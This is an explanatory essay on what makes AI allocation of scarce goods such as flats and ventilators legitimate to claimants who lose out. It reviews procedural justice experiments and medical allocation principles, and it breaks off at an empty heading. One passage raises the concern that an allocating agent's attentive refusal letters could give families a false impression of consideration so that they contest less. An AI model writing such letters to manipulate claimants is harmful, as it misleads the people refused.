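# What makes allocation decisions by AI agents legitimate to the people who lose out

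## What it means for a losing claimant to find a decision legitimate

Allocation under scarcity means deciding who gets a good, such as a donor organ, an intensive-care bed or public housing, when there is too little for everyone with a claim to it. Officials, doctors and committees have long made these decisions, and AI systems now do parts of this work. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes systems that filter applicants and triage claims, and cites a 2020 study of AI use across 142 US federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies. An allocating agent is an AI system that decides, ranks or recommends who receives the scarce good. A claimant is a person with some claim to the good, and a losing claimant is one who does not receive it. When will losing claimants accept such an agent's decision, and when would they be right to accept it?

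A hypothetical city has 10 vacant flats and 40 households that qualify for one. The council hands the allocation to an AI agent, which reads the applications, ranks the households and writes to each of them. Ten households move in, and the other 30 receive a refusal.

Many official decisions can, at least in principle, give everyone what they are due. A tax office that makes no mistakes charges each person the right amount. But if the housing agent reads every file perfectly and applies the council's rules correctly, thirty qualifying households still go without a home, as they would under a lottery. Where the good is an intensive-care bed, a patient who is correctly refused may die. Accuracy answers the complaint "you got my case wrong", but a mother can agree that the agent got her case right and still ask why her two years of waiting should count for less than a neighbour's damp bedroom.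 She is objecting to a criterion, meaning a feature of claimants that counts towards priority, and reading the files more carefully won't settle her objection.

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who began the experimental study of fair procedure in the 1970s, drew a related distinction between conflicts about truth and conflicts of interest. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, considers the distinction hard to maintain in practice. The example of the flats supports this, since one refusal may depend both on whether the bedroom is damp, which is a question of fact, and on how much damp should count, which is not. Still, the distinction explains why a council that responds to every complaint by citing its error rate will leave many of them unanswered.

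### Acceptance, belief and right

Acceptance is a losing claimant's willingness to go along with the decision, but what people say about accepting it can differ from what they do. In a California survey that MacCoun reviews, people's trust in the legal authorities they had dealt with was fairly strongly associated with saying they accepted the outcome (a coefficient of 0.46) and only weakly associated with a direct measure of compliance (0.12). The survey's researchers pointed out that fear of force or punishment can also produce compliance. Exhaustion or a lack of money for a lawyer can do the same. If none of the thirty households complains, the council has therefore learned very little about what they think.

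Perceived legitimacy is a person's belief that the decision-maker had the right to decide and decided properly. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, follow the sociologist Max Weber and identify it by two feelings, an obligation to obey the authority and trust and confidence in it.

A decision-maker has warranted legitimacy when it actually has that right and uses it properly, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) draws the same distinction between a descriptive concept, which concerns beliefs, and a normative one, which concerns justification. Philosophers disagree about what provides the justification. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. An allocating agent might pass this test, since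 each household is badly placed to weigh the other 39 claims. But each household also has a strong reason to want a flat for itself, and it is unclear how that reason should count in Raz's test. John Rawls adds that legitimacy requires less than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. A refused household may be right that the council's rules are second-best and yet have good reason to abide by the result.

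A claimant can believe a decision is legitimate without good reason, or doubt it despite good reason to believe it. While MacCoun was studying injury lawsuits, a collaborator watched the lawyers in one case work out a settlement with no clients in the room. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on a robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. The terms may have been good, but the hearing could not affect them, even though everything about it suggested that it could. A housing office could mislead the thirty households in the same way by inviting them to speak after it had finalized the list.

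The opposite case comes from an experiment by Linda Skitka and David Houston, also in MacCoun's review, in which people judged the verdict in a criminal trial. When the evidence was ambiguous, the fairness of the proceedings affected what they thought of the verdict. But when they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however properly the court had behaved. This was reasonable, because they knew something the court did not. In the housing example, a family who know that one of the ten winners lied about their income will reject the list even if the agent checked every document it had the right to check.

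### Why people who lose care about procedure

Procedural justice is the fairness of the decision process, as distinct from the fairness of who gets what. Psychologists have offered different reasons why it would matter to someone who has just lost, and these reasons have different implications for what the council should do.

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and several ways of settling them, described without words such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the fairest was the one in which advocates argue each side and a third party then decides. Thibaut and Walker explained this preference by distinguishing two kinds of control. Decision control is power over the final result, and process control is power over the evidence and arguments that the decider hears. People who bargain keep both, people in an adversarial trial keep only process control,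 and people before an inquisitor, who investigates as well as rules, keep neither. Later researchers renamed process control "voice", the chance to put one's case before a decision. Thibaut and Walker thought people value voice because it gives them some indirect influence over what they get.

The process for a household filling in the council's form is close to the inquisitorial end, since the council chose the questions and the agent does the rest. If people want control, the council should let households submit evidence that could move them up the list before it is final, because a hearing after that would be worth nothing to them.

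The social psychologist Gerald Leventhal began with how resources are allocated, so his 1980 list of six rules fits the example of the flats more closely than anything drawn from courtrooms. The middle column below follows the account by Bobocel and Gosse (2015) in *Procedural Justice*.

| Rule | What it asks of a procedure | A breach in the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment across people and over time | The agent counts a child's asthma for one household and ignores it for another |
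| Bias suppression | No room for self-interest or fixed preconceptions | The agent marks down applicants with foreign names |
| Accuracy | As much good information and informed opinion as possible | The agent relies on income figures two years out of date |
| Correctability | Opportunities to change or reverse wrong decisions | The council hands over the keys before anyone can point out an error |
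| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone the decision may affect | Nobody asks disabled applicants which flats they could live in |
| Ethicality | Agreement with the moral standards people hold | The agent searches applicants' private messages for evidence |

Leventhal's rules were mostly speculation when he proposed them. In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler (1988) tested them, along with Thibaut and Walker's two kinds of control, on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Chances to present one's side, the quality of the decision, absence of bias, ethical conduct and opportunities to correct errors each independently affected whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly. So did the authorities' honesty and whether they seemed to be trying to be fair, neither of which is a separate rule in Leventhal's list. Consistency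 was not among the factors that made a difference, which is odd because four earlier studies had found it to be the main thing people look for. One plausible explanation is that a driver at a traffic stop doesn't know how the officer treated the last driver. Forty households competing for the same ten flats can compare their letters, so consistency probably matters more to them.

The rules can also conflict. Tyler gives the example of judges, who can fit a sentence to the individual defendant only if they are free to give different sentences for the same crime. A housing agent that adjusts its decisions to each family's circumstances will face the same problem when families compare those decisions.

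Like Thibaut and Walker, Leventhal assumed that people want fair procedures because they tend to produce fair outcomes. That seems to be only part of the reason. In the 1980s New Jersey made nonbinding arbitration hearings compulsory for car-accident claims worth up to $15,000, expecting to clear its courts faster, but cases took longer. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% as litigants went to the hearings instead. When researchers asked why, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story above winning. MacCoun allows that people may flatter themselves in surveys, but these litigants also acted on the preference.

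Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people judge a procedure's fairness by what it implies about their place in the group. A procedure seems fair when it indicates that they are full members who will not be excluded or treated as second-class. In *Procedural Context and Culture*, Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) name three things people look for: whether the authority decides on a full and open assessment of the facts (neutrality), whether it considers their needs and tries to be fair (trust in benevolence), and whether it treats them with the respect due to a member (status recognition). They tested whether these judgments explain why people value voice, the chance to state their case. In one study, 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong each recalled a real dispute and rated how it had gone. If voice matters because of what it conveys about standing, its link with perceived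 fairness should shrink once the analysis accounts for the three judgments. It mostly did, both in this study and in a second one with American and Japanese students. The evidence is correlational, and the students were considering quarrels with acquaintances or an imaginary dispute, which are quite different from a family being refused a home.

In one of their results, trust in benevolence was more closely correlated with perceived fairness when a third party was involved than when two people settled things themselves. Lind and colleagues had predicted this because people who hand power to a third party worry that it will be used arbitrarily or malevolently. An agent allocating flats holds that kind of power, but it is unclear what it would mean to trust its benevolence. Households might instead ask whether the council behind it is benevolent.

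The relational account also has a weakness, because it depends on people caring about the group. In a survey of union members, fair procedure was associated with accepting a supervisor's decision, except among people who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. MacCoun reports that such people are fairly rare, but a housing list may include many recent arrivals who have no particular reason yet to regard the city as theirs.

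Lind and Tyler expected people to care about both their standing and the outcome. Which concern people express may depend on when they are asked. In another study that MacCoun describes, people asked before a decision preferred the procedure likely to get them the best result, while people asked afterwards judged the procedure by how it had treated them. A council that surveys its forty applicants in advance and its thirty losers later could therefore get two different accounts of what they wanted. MacCoun doubts that either account is simply the true one. The later one may reflect people's efforts to come to terms with losing.

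### What changes when one model decides

None of these researchers was writing about machines, but Abiri is, and he mainly argues that good performance does not confer authority. Alignment research examines whether an AI system pursues the right objectives safely, while legitimacy concerns what right anyone had to set those objectives. Abiri observes that social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should govern speech.

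Abiri's solution has three parts. The first is "integration": people should be able to see that a body they already recognise made the rules, so the council would vote on the ranking criteria rather than leave them to a software vendor. The second is "familiarity": the rules and reasons should come in forms people know how to use, such as a plain rulebook with stable categories. The third is "contestation": people should be able to get an impartial review with real remedies, for example through an appeal.

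The essay is a synthesis of legal and political theory, and the most direct evidence it cites has mixed implications. In China, Fu, Xu and Zhang found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy even of online censorship, though by less than voice and respectful treatment did. Orderly procedure can evidently lead people to see a decision as legitimate even when its justification is doubtful. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing", but it is hard to state under Abiri's own definition of legitimacy as the belief of the governed. Abiri credits that definition to the political theorist David Beetham, whose own view was stricter. In a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beetham held that power over people is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", not because they believe in it. A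 council could win over all thirty households with a solemn process and still fail this test if the rule that actually ordered the list would have appalled them.

Scale makes such a gap harder to notice. Suppose the agent reads "staying with my sister" as secure housing. A caseworker with the same habit would apply it only to their own files, while the agent will apply it to every file where the phrase appears, in every city that uses the same model. If 1,000 people apply and 5% of decisions are wrong, a department's caseworkers might scatter the fifty mistakes across different kinds of applicants, but a single misreading by the agent may place all fifty on families sleeping on relatives' floors. The agent even satisfies Leventhal's consistency rule, since it treats all of these families alike. Each family sees only its own letter and cannot tell a close call from a systematic fault. However,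 one correction to the model can repair every later case, which is faster than retraining a department.

The agent can also write every household its own statement of reasons, the explanation a losing claimant receives for a refusal, at almost no cost. Abiri recommends short letters in plain language that connect the facts of the case to the published considerations. On Thibaut and Walker's account, such a letter comes too late to give the household any control, unless it helps them challenge the decision. On Lind and Tyler's account, the letter could matter a great deal in itself, because a careful letter suggests that the city took the family seriously. The worry is that this impression could be created just to discourage challenges. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, in the hope that fewer customers would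 contest their claims. Court hearings and formal meetings at least take someone's time, but a language model can write an attentive letter even when nothing in the family's application could have affected the ranking.

MacCoun suggests studying this by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it actually determines results, which doesn't require first settling what a just outcome would be. For the flats, a researcher could simply change what a household wrote in its application, run the agent again, and see whether the household's result changes.

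## How much a fair procedure changes the reaction to losing

A council that publishes its criteria, hears every household and allows appeals will still refuse thirty of the forty. The most directly relevant experiments suggest that these steps make those thirty only slightly more willing to accept the result. A good procedure improves people's opinion of the procedure more than their acceptance of the decision, which depends far more on whether they got what they wanted.

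Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation for why researchers had expected more in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. In 2009 they went through 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure itself, and only three of those looked specifically at acceptance of the decision. The other articles relied on people's opinions, and found that those who thought a procedure was fair were also more willing to accept its result. The California survey in MacCoun's review, where trust in the authorities was associated with acceptance, is evidence of this type. But a council can choose only its procedure, not what applicants think of it, so it needs to know how much acceptance changes when the procedure does.

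### Why two moderate effects make a small one

Esaiasson and colleagues propose a model with four links. The actual procedure affects how fair people think it was (A), and perceived fairness affects whether they accept the decision (B). Outcome favourability, meaning how far the decision gives people what they wanted, affects how fair they think the procedure was (C) and also affects acceptance directly (D). A change in procedure therefore adds A × B to acceptance, while a favourable outcome adds D plus C × B.

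The researchers tested the model in 27 experiments in Sweden, 18 with imagined scenarios (vignettes) and nine in the field. In one vignette experiment, 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools. Some read that residents had decided in a referendum, others that expert officials had. On scales from 0 to 1, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and acceptance was 0.378 higher at the top of the fairness scale than at the bottom. Multiplying the two gives an effect on acceptance of 0.108 through perceived fairness. The referendum's direct effect was −0.011, so its total effect was 0.097. Getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by 0.397, of which 0.323 was direct and 0.074 came from making the procedure look fairer. On the seven-point scale that the travellers used, the referendum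 raised acceptance by about 0.6 points and getting the preferred decision raised it by about 2.4.

Each link seems fairly strong on its own, but only 38% of any gain in perceived fairness carries over into acceptance (link B). Suppose the council found a perfect procedure that moved every household from thinking the process completely unfair to thinking it completely fair. With the same link B, acceptance would rise by 0.378, slightly less than the effect of getting the preferred outcome. The referendum raised perceived fairness by a little over a quarter of that full range, and Esaiasson and colleagues consider a direct vote probably the most effective procedural tool that democratic authorities have.

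In the field experiments, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party, and varied how each class made its decision. They later ran a robustness study on a local ban on begging, with 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel. The table compares two of the field experiments with the station experiment and the robustness study.

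| Participants | What the researchers varied | Procedure → perceived fairness (A) | Perceived fairness → acceptance (B) | Total effect of procedure | Total effect of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 travellers | Referendum or expert officials | 0.285 | 0.378 | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| 118 students | Expert decision with or without prior discussion | 0.166 | 0.266 | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
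| 210 students | Class vote with a neutral or a biased organiser | 0.102 | 0.496 | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| 1,001 adults | Referendum or elected council | 0.123 | 0.467 | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

The experiment on prior discussion is the closest to a housing office that lets applicants speak before an expert body decides. Having a say made the process seem fairer but barely increased acceptance, though with so few students the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Interference by a biased organiser had a larger effect. After a class voted, the experimenters intervened on behalf of the losing option and made everyone vote again. Keeping the vote neutral had more than half the effect of getting the preferred result. This is a single experiment, but it suggests that the council would gain more from removing an obvious abuse than from refining a procedure that is already decent.

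The outcome had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 experiments, while the procedure had one in only seven. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as "about twice as strong", but this understates the difference, since their estimates average about 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. The experiments aren't all independent, because they come from twelve rounds of data collection and some share participants. Still, the robustness study found the same pattern, and respondents in the two survey experiments of *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

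The outcome had a smaller average effect in the field, where real money was at stake, than in the vignettes (about 0.21 versus 0.39), perhaps because the classmates in the field had discussed the choice and each stood to lose only a share of a party. The average effect of procedure was close to zero in both settings.

The totals for procedure are the most reliable of these numbers because the researchers assigned the procedures at random. Link B is less reliable because it connects two answers that the same person gave within minutes. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that a one-way influence from fairness to acceptance is probably too simple. Someone who has already decided to accept a result may call the process fair for that reason.

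In 25 of the 27 experiments, losers rated the same procedure as less fair than winners did (Link C). So if the thirty refused households rate the process poorly, the council can't conclude from their ratings alone that the process was poor.

### Whether losers care more about procedure than winners do

These averages mix winners with losers, and winners have little reason to complain about procedure. An older review, *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), covered 45 independent samples in settings that included hiring, layoffs, pay freezes and arbitration. The most common pattern was that procedural fairness was more strongly related to people's reactions when the outcome was bad, which also means that a bad outcome did less damage when the procedure was fair.

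One experiment in the review measured conduct as well as opinion. Jerald Greenberg had participants do clerical work and paid only some of them in proportion to their performance. He also varied whether the method of judging their work was valid and how considerately the experimenter treated them, then measured how much money they took that wasn't theirs. They stole the most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) reports a similar pattern in three studies of employees who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and people who knew they would soon have to leave. Among those who thought the procedure was fair, reactions were unrelated to how bad they considered the outcome.

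If this held for the flats, a good procedure would have the largest effect on the thirty households the council is worried about. But Esaiasson and colleagues report no sign of such an interaction in their data, and the disagreement has several possible explanations.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld tabulated the studies that had found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, and they did not run a meta-analysis because the measures varied too much. Their review therefore shows that the pattern occurs in many settings, but not how often it is absent or how large it usually is. Many of the field studies also measured perceived fairness instead of varying the procedure. Losing tends to lower perceived fairness, so the losers who still call a procedure fair may be the ones who were less bothered by losing. This would produce the pattern even if the procedure had no effect.

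The procedures also differed. A referendum and an elected council are both respectable ways to decide, while Greenberg compared a considerate experimenter with an inconsiderate one. Low statistical power may also be part of the explanation. In the station experiment, the standard error of the procedure's total effect was 0.029, and the standard error of a difference between losers and winners would be about twice that. The referendum could therefore have raised acceptance by 0.15 among losers and 0.05 among winners without the difference being statistically significant.

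The disagreement may not matter much for the council, because procedure can matter more to losers than to winners and still leave most losers unhappy. If the whole average effect of 0.04 came from losers, who made up half the participants, the effect on losers would be 0.08, about a quarter of the effect of the outcome.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld sometimes found the opposite pattern on one type of measure, people's evaluations of themselves. Brockner (2002) later argued in *Making sense of procedural fairness* that high procedural fairness can either reduce or heighten the influence of the outcome, depending on the reaction being measured. One plausible explanation is that people rejected by a fair process have only themselves to blame. The risk that they will think less of themselves is obvious in hiring. It should be smaller when flats go to the households in greatest need, since a refusal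 then implies only that others needed a home more, but calling a family "low-scoring" in the letter could bring the risk back.

### From public policies to a single applicant

Every experiment by Esaiasson and colleagues concerned a policy that binds a whole group at once, but a refused household gets a decision about itself. The researchers note this difference and cite a suggestion by Leung, Tong and Lind that procedure may matter less when citizens react together to a tax increase than when one of them faces a planning office or the police. If so, the estimates from these experiments would be too low for households that receive the refusal letters.

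There are also reasons to think that the outcome would matter at least as much. Most participants in the vignettes had only an opinion at stake, while a refused family may be sleeping on a relative's floor. Esaiasson and colleagues describe survey experiments in which Earle and Siegrist found that the procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. In many earlier laboratory experiments on decisions about individuals, the outcome affected reactions far more than the procedure did. According to Esaiasson and colleagues, the researchers treated those outcome effects as a check that participants had noticed whether they won.

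The council makes both kinds of decision. When it votes to count medical need for more than waiting time, it sets a policy, and the Swedish results apply fairly directly. The way the council adopted the rule probably won't do much to win over the households it disfavours. The results are a much weaker guide to how a family will react when the agent applies the rule to its file.

These studies also cover only one decision at a time. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over the years, even if they do little to make people accept a single decision. A waiting list could undermine that trust, because the same household may lose round after round. *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* reports an experiment with referendums in which losing three times lowered the perceived legitimacy of the political system. The losses led people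 to doubt that the procedure was fair, even though it was democratic.

### Experiments with AI allocation

Research on algorithms is closer to the case of the flats, since it usually concerns decisions about individuals. In an early study, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Wang, Harper and Zhu asked workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk to judge an algorithm that awards a qualification for better-paid tasks. Each worker saw a randomly chosen result, pass or fail, along with error rates that were either similar across demographic groups or very different. Workers judged the algorithm fairer when they passed and when it showed no group bias, but passing had the larger effect. Approval from the ten households that get flats is therefore weak evidence that the agent treats different groups equally.

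Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, had 929 people in Germany go through four imagined allocations: tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences, waited while a simulated group of 40 others appeared to do the same, and then learned whether the AI had given them what they wanted. Each person got a favourable result in two scenarios and an unfavourable one in the other two.

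The researchers also varied transparency between participants. One group saw a blank screen before the result. Another read a few sentences about the factors the AI had weighed. A third group got a technical account of the optimisation algorithm, with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences. Esch and colleagues expected the short account to work best, especially for people who had lost.

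The outcome was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system. Transparency had no overall effect on any of them. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if an effect exists with how likely they are if it doesn't. For acceptance, the data were about 300 times more likely if transparency had no effect than if it had one. They were also about 75 times more likely if transparency made no more difference to losers than to winners, contrary to the pattern Brockner and Wiesenfeld described. The Bayes factor for the outcome's effect on acceptance was around 10 to the power of 160, which makes it nearly certain that the effect exists but doesn't measure its size.

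The one exception was that losers who had rated the task as a job for a human rather than a machine thought the result less fair. This link was strongest among people who had read the technical account, so describing a neural network to a family that wanted a person to look at its case may do some harm.

The experiment tested only a narrow form of transparency. The texts described how the system worked in general but didn't tell participants why they had lost, and participants couldn't correct a mistake or challenge the result. They also knew that no real kindergarten place was at stake. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that publishing a general description of the agent will make people react better to losing, but it has little bearing on whether a letter about the household's own case would.

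A companion study used real decisions with modest stakes. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, examined how 329 students in 39 university courses reacted to the allocation of presentation and project topics. The same matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course. In some courses the lecturer said that an AI had assigned them, and in others the lecturer claimed to have done it personally and took a break of two or three minutes to make this believable. In about half of the courses the lecturer also told students that the process was fair.

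Neither the supposed decision-maker nor the assurance of fairness changed how fair the students thought the process was. The Bayes factors were about 0.19, or roughly five to one against an effect, which is much weaker evidence than in the larger experiment. How favourably students rated their topic was strongly associated with everything else they reported, from perceived fairness to outrage. But they gave these ratings after the allocation, so a student who felt well treated may have come to like the topic more. The study didn't measure acceptance, but it suggests that a housing office will gain little by simply assuring applicants that its process is fair.

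### When someone on the losing side vouches for the process

A similar sentence worked better in experiments where it came from someone else, a politician on the losers' own side. Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner (2023), in *How to be Gracious about Political Loss*, tested "good loser" messages modelled on party leaders' concession speeches after elections. Their three survey experiments had about 4,700 participants in Sweden and Norway. Participants stated their view on a local ban on begging and then imagined that the decision had gone one way or the other. Some of the losers then learned that a party leader who had wanted the same result was disappointed and thought the decision wrong, but added that this is how it is in a democracy. The council majority that had made the decision sent no message.

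In Study 1, participants in Sweden rated the fairness of the way the decision was made from 1 ("not fair at all") to 7 ("very fair"). Losers rated it 0.93 points lower than winners did. According to the supplementary results, a message from a leader raised losers' ratings by 0.88 points, and the researchers describe the two effects as being on a par. This slightly overstates the message's relative effect, because the 0.93-point gap compares winners with all losers, including those who had read a message. Winners averaged 4.79 and losers who had seen no message averaged 3.46, so the message closed about two-thirds of a 1.33-point gap.

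In Study 2, in Norway, participants watched a video and chose among five answers, so its numbers can't be compared directly with those from Study 1. The script had a generic version of the message, which added "Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose", and a specific version, which described a fair fight in which both sides had been able to defend their positions. The supplementary results show that the generic version raised perceived fairness by 0.35 and the specific version by 0.25. Both effects are smaller than the 0.93 from Study 1 but larger than the penalty for losing in Study 2, which was 0.12. The researchers put the penalties from all three experiments on a common scale, and the table below converts the other Study 1 results in the same way.

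| Effect | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing, on perceived fairness | −0.66 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Leader only complains, on losers' perceived fairness | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.22 |
| Generic message, on losers' perceived fairness | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Specific message, on losers' perceived fairness | Not tested | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Generic message, on losers' acceptance | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.29 | 0.16 (not significant) |

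The generic message raised perceived fairness in all three studies, but it raised acceptance significantly in only one. This is roughly what the earlier experiments would lead us to expect. If acceptance rises by about 40% of the gain in perceived fairness, the 0.88-point gain in Study 1 should have raised acceptance by about 0.35 points on the seven-point scale. The measured increase was 0.13 points, with a margin of error that includes both 0.35 and zero.

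It is less clear which part of the message has the effect. In the University of Gothenburg's *Good loser messages support democracy*, Esaiasson says a leader must first confirm that the losing side has a point and only then bring up the rules of the game. In the first two studies, a leader who complained without mentioning the rules had no significant effect. But in the supplementary results for Study 3, also from Norway, the complaint alone had nearly as large an effect as either full message, so some losers may mainly want to hear that their side was right.

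The effect may also shrink as the stakes rise. In Study 1, the message added 1.07 points among people who didn't care about the issue at all and 0.70 among those who cared most, where the effect was no longer statistically significant. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a trend, but almost every household on a housing list would be in the group that cares most.

For the flats, the closest equivalent to the party leader would be a tenants' association or an advice worker who had argued for the refused families. A letter from the council is more like the lecturer telling students that the process was fair, which had no effect. But the two sets of experiments are too different to prove that their results differed because of who delivered the message, and Study 3 found no difference between a political leader and a local newspaper as the messenger.

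In each of these studies, the council used the same procedure whether or not losers received a message. Losers' opinion of the procedure improved because of what somebody told them afterwards, and the same words might have worked just as well if it had been rigged. Esaiasson's condition for accepting a political loss is that everyone played by the rules "without cheating". A tenants' association could honestly vouch for that only if the council had let it examine how the agent ranked the forty households.

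## Choosing the criteria and deciding who approves them

Before an agent can rank forty households, someone has to decide which facts about them count. Medical ethicists have debated this kind of question in detail because hospitals regularly have fewer organs or intensive-care beds than patients who need them. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) reviews eight principles and groups them under four values: treating people equally, helping the worst off, producing the greatest benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness.

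Some argue that "medical need" can't determine who gets treatment without principles for ranking patients. A doctor can estimate how long each patient would live with a new liver, but the estimate doesn't show whether a patient with more years to gain should come before one who will die sooner without a transplant. "Housing need" has the same problem, because any measure an agent could use already includes a judgement about whether damp is worse than overcrowding.

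| Value | Principle | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Lottery | Everyone has the same chance, and corruption is difficult | It ignores whether a patient would gain 40 years or four months |
| Equal treatment | First come, first served | It requires little information, and doctors needn't take a bed from one patient to give it to a later arrival | It favours people who are well off and well informed |
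| Helping the worst off | Sickest first | It helps those in the most danger now | It ignores how much the treatment will help, and who will become just as ill later |
| Helping the worst off | Youngest first | It helps those who would otherwise die having had the least life | Applied strictly, it puts a baby before a 20-year-old |
| Greatest benefit | Save the most lives | Every life has value, so nobody has to compare them | It ignores how long people have lived and how long they will live |
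| Greatest benefit | Prognosis, or most years of life | More years of life are better than fewer | It may give extra years to people who have already had many |
| Social usefulness | Instrumental value | Treating a nurse can save the nurse's patients | People disagree about who is useful, and finding out can be demeaning |
| Social usefulness | Reciprocity | People who made sacrifices, such as past organ donors, deserve something in return | It may require intrusive inquiries into how people have lived |

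Persad and colleagues conclude that no principle is enough by itself. Other principles can make up for one that only leaves out something important, but a principle that lets in something irrelevant will distort any system that includes it. They reject both first-come, first-served and sickest-first for this reason. People with money, connections and free time tend to reach the front of a queue, so it isn't the natural lottery it may look like.

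Persad and colleagues consider sickest-first allocation arbitrary when shortages persist. Suppose one patient will die this month without a new liver, and another has a progressive disease that will be just as dangerous next year. Treating the sicker patient now makes sense if there will be a liver for the other one later. But if livers are still scarce next year, saving the second patient then will mean letting someone else die. Sickest-first allocation also rewards hospitals for making patients look sicker than they are, which some American transplant centres have done.

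Social usefulness has a troubling history as a criterion. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle considered people's social worth and dependants when deciding who would get dialysis, and favoured parents and churchgoers. Two critics remarked that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure. Persad and colleagues would give priority for future usefulness (instrumental value) only in public health emergencies, and for past contributions (reciprocity) only to people who are hard to replace and have made serious sacrifices.

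Persad and colleagues propose the complete lives system, which combines youngest-first, prognosis, saving the most lives and lotteries, with instrumental value added in emergencies. People aged roughly 15 to 40 would have the best chance of treatment, because they have begun long-term plans that they need a full life to carry out. Persad and colleagues argue against the charge of ageism that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so an age rule doesn't divide people permanently as a rule about race or sex would. This reply works best for a rule that has existed for a lifetime. A 65-year-old who loses out under a new rule has lived forty years longer than a 25-year-old, but never had the priority that 25-year-olds now get.

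### How the 2020 pandemic recommendations combined the principles

In March 2020, when hospitals expected to run short of ventilators, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues published *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, which started from the same four values but put the greatest benefit first. It recommended that doctors save as many patients with a reasonable life expectancy as they could, compare how much longer patients would live only when their chances of survival were similar, and draw lots when their prognoses were too close to separate. It also recommended giving front-line health workers priority because other patients depend on them, and said that taking part in vaccine or drug research could be used to break ties.

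Emanuel and colleagues ruled out first-come, first-served, which would favour people who lived near a hospital and penalise those who fell ill later because they had followed public health advice. They would prioritise the sickest or the youngest only when doing so was consistent with producing the greatest benefit.

Rhodes, in *Pandemic Justice*, objected that the recommendations were inconsistent, because maximising benefit takes no account of who receives it, while helping the worst off does. The ranking of the values mostly removes this conflict. But if the worst off get priority only when helping them also does the most good, being worst off gives a patient no independent claim.

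Rhodes preferred a simpler form of triage, in which doctors exclude only the patients least likely to survive and then treat the others by urgency. It is doubtful that someone who would live for eleven months deserves a ventilator less than someone who would live for twelve. This concern matters more when an AI agent does the ranking, because an agent can separate forty households by tiny differences that a caseworker would ignore.

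### Three households and one flat

Suppose the housing agent has filled nine of the ten flats, and these three households have the strongest claims to the last one.

| Household | Time on the list | Present home | What the flat would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother and her daughter | Two years | One dry but cramped room | The daughter would have her own bedroom |
| A couple and their son | Eight months | A damp flat that has twice put the son in hospital with asthma | Three people would escape an immediate danger |
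| Two parents and three children | Four months | A relative's living room | Five people would have a home of their own |

The mother gets the flat under first-come, first-served. The couple get it if the council puts the worst off first, in the sense of the most urgent case, and the family of five get it if the council aims to help the most people. Whichever household the council chooses, the other two can each name a respectable principle that would have housed them. The council has to explain why its principle should take precedence over theirs.

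The medical arguments apply only partly to housing. Emanuel and colleagues point out that hospitals use waiting time to allocate kidneys, where the shortage is long-standing and patients can survive without a transplant. Most households can survive a wait too, so a queue is more defensible for flats than for ventilators. But the mother may have applied early because a friend explained the system to her, and a family that moved to the city last winter couldn't have joined the list two years ago.

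Urgency also depends on how a person's situation will change. If the family of five must leave the relative's living room in the spring, they will be worse off if they wait, like the patient with progressive liver disease, and it matters whether another flat will be free by then. Counting the people helped has a different drawback, since it would put someone who lives alone behind every family in every round.

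### What the public and doctors consider fair

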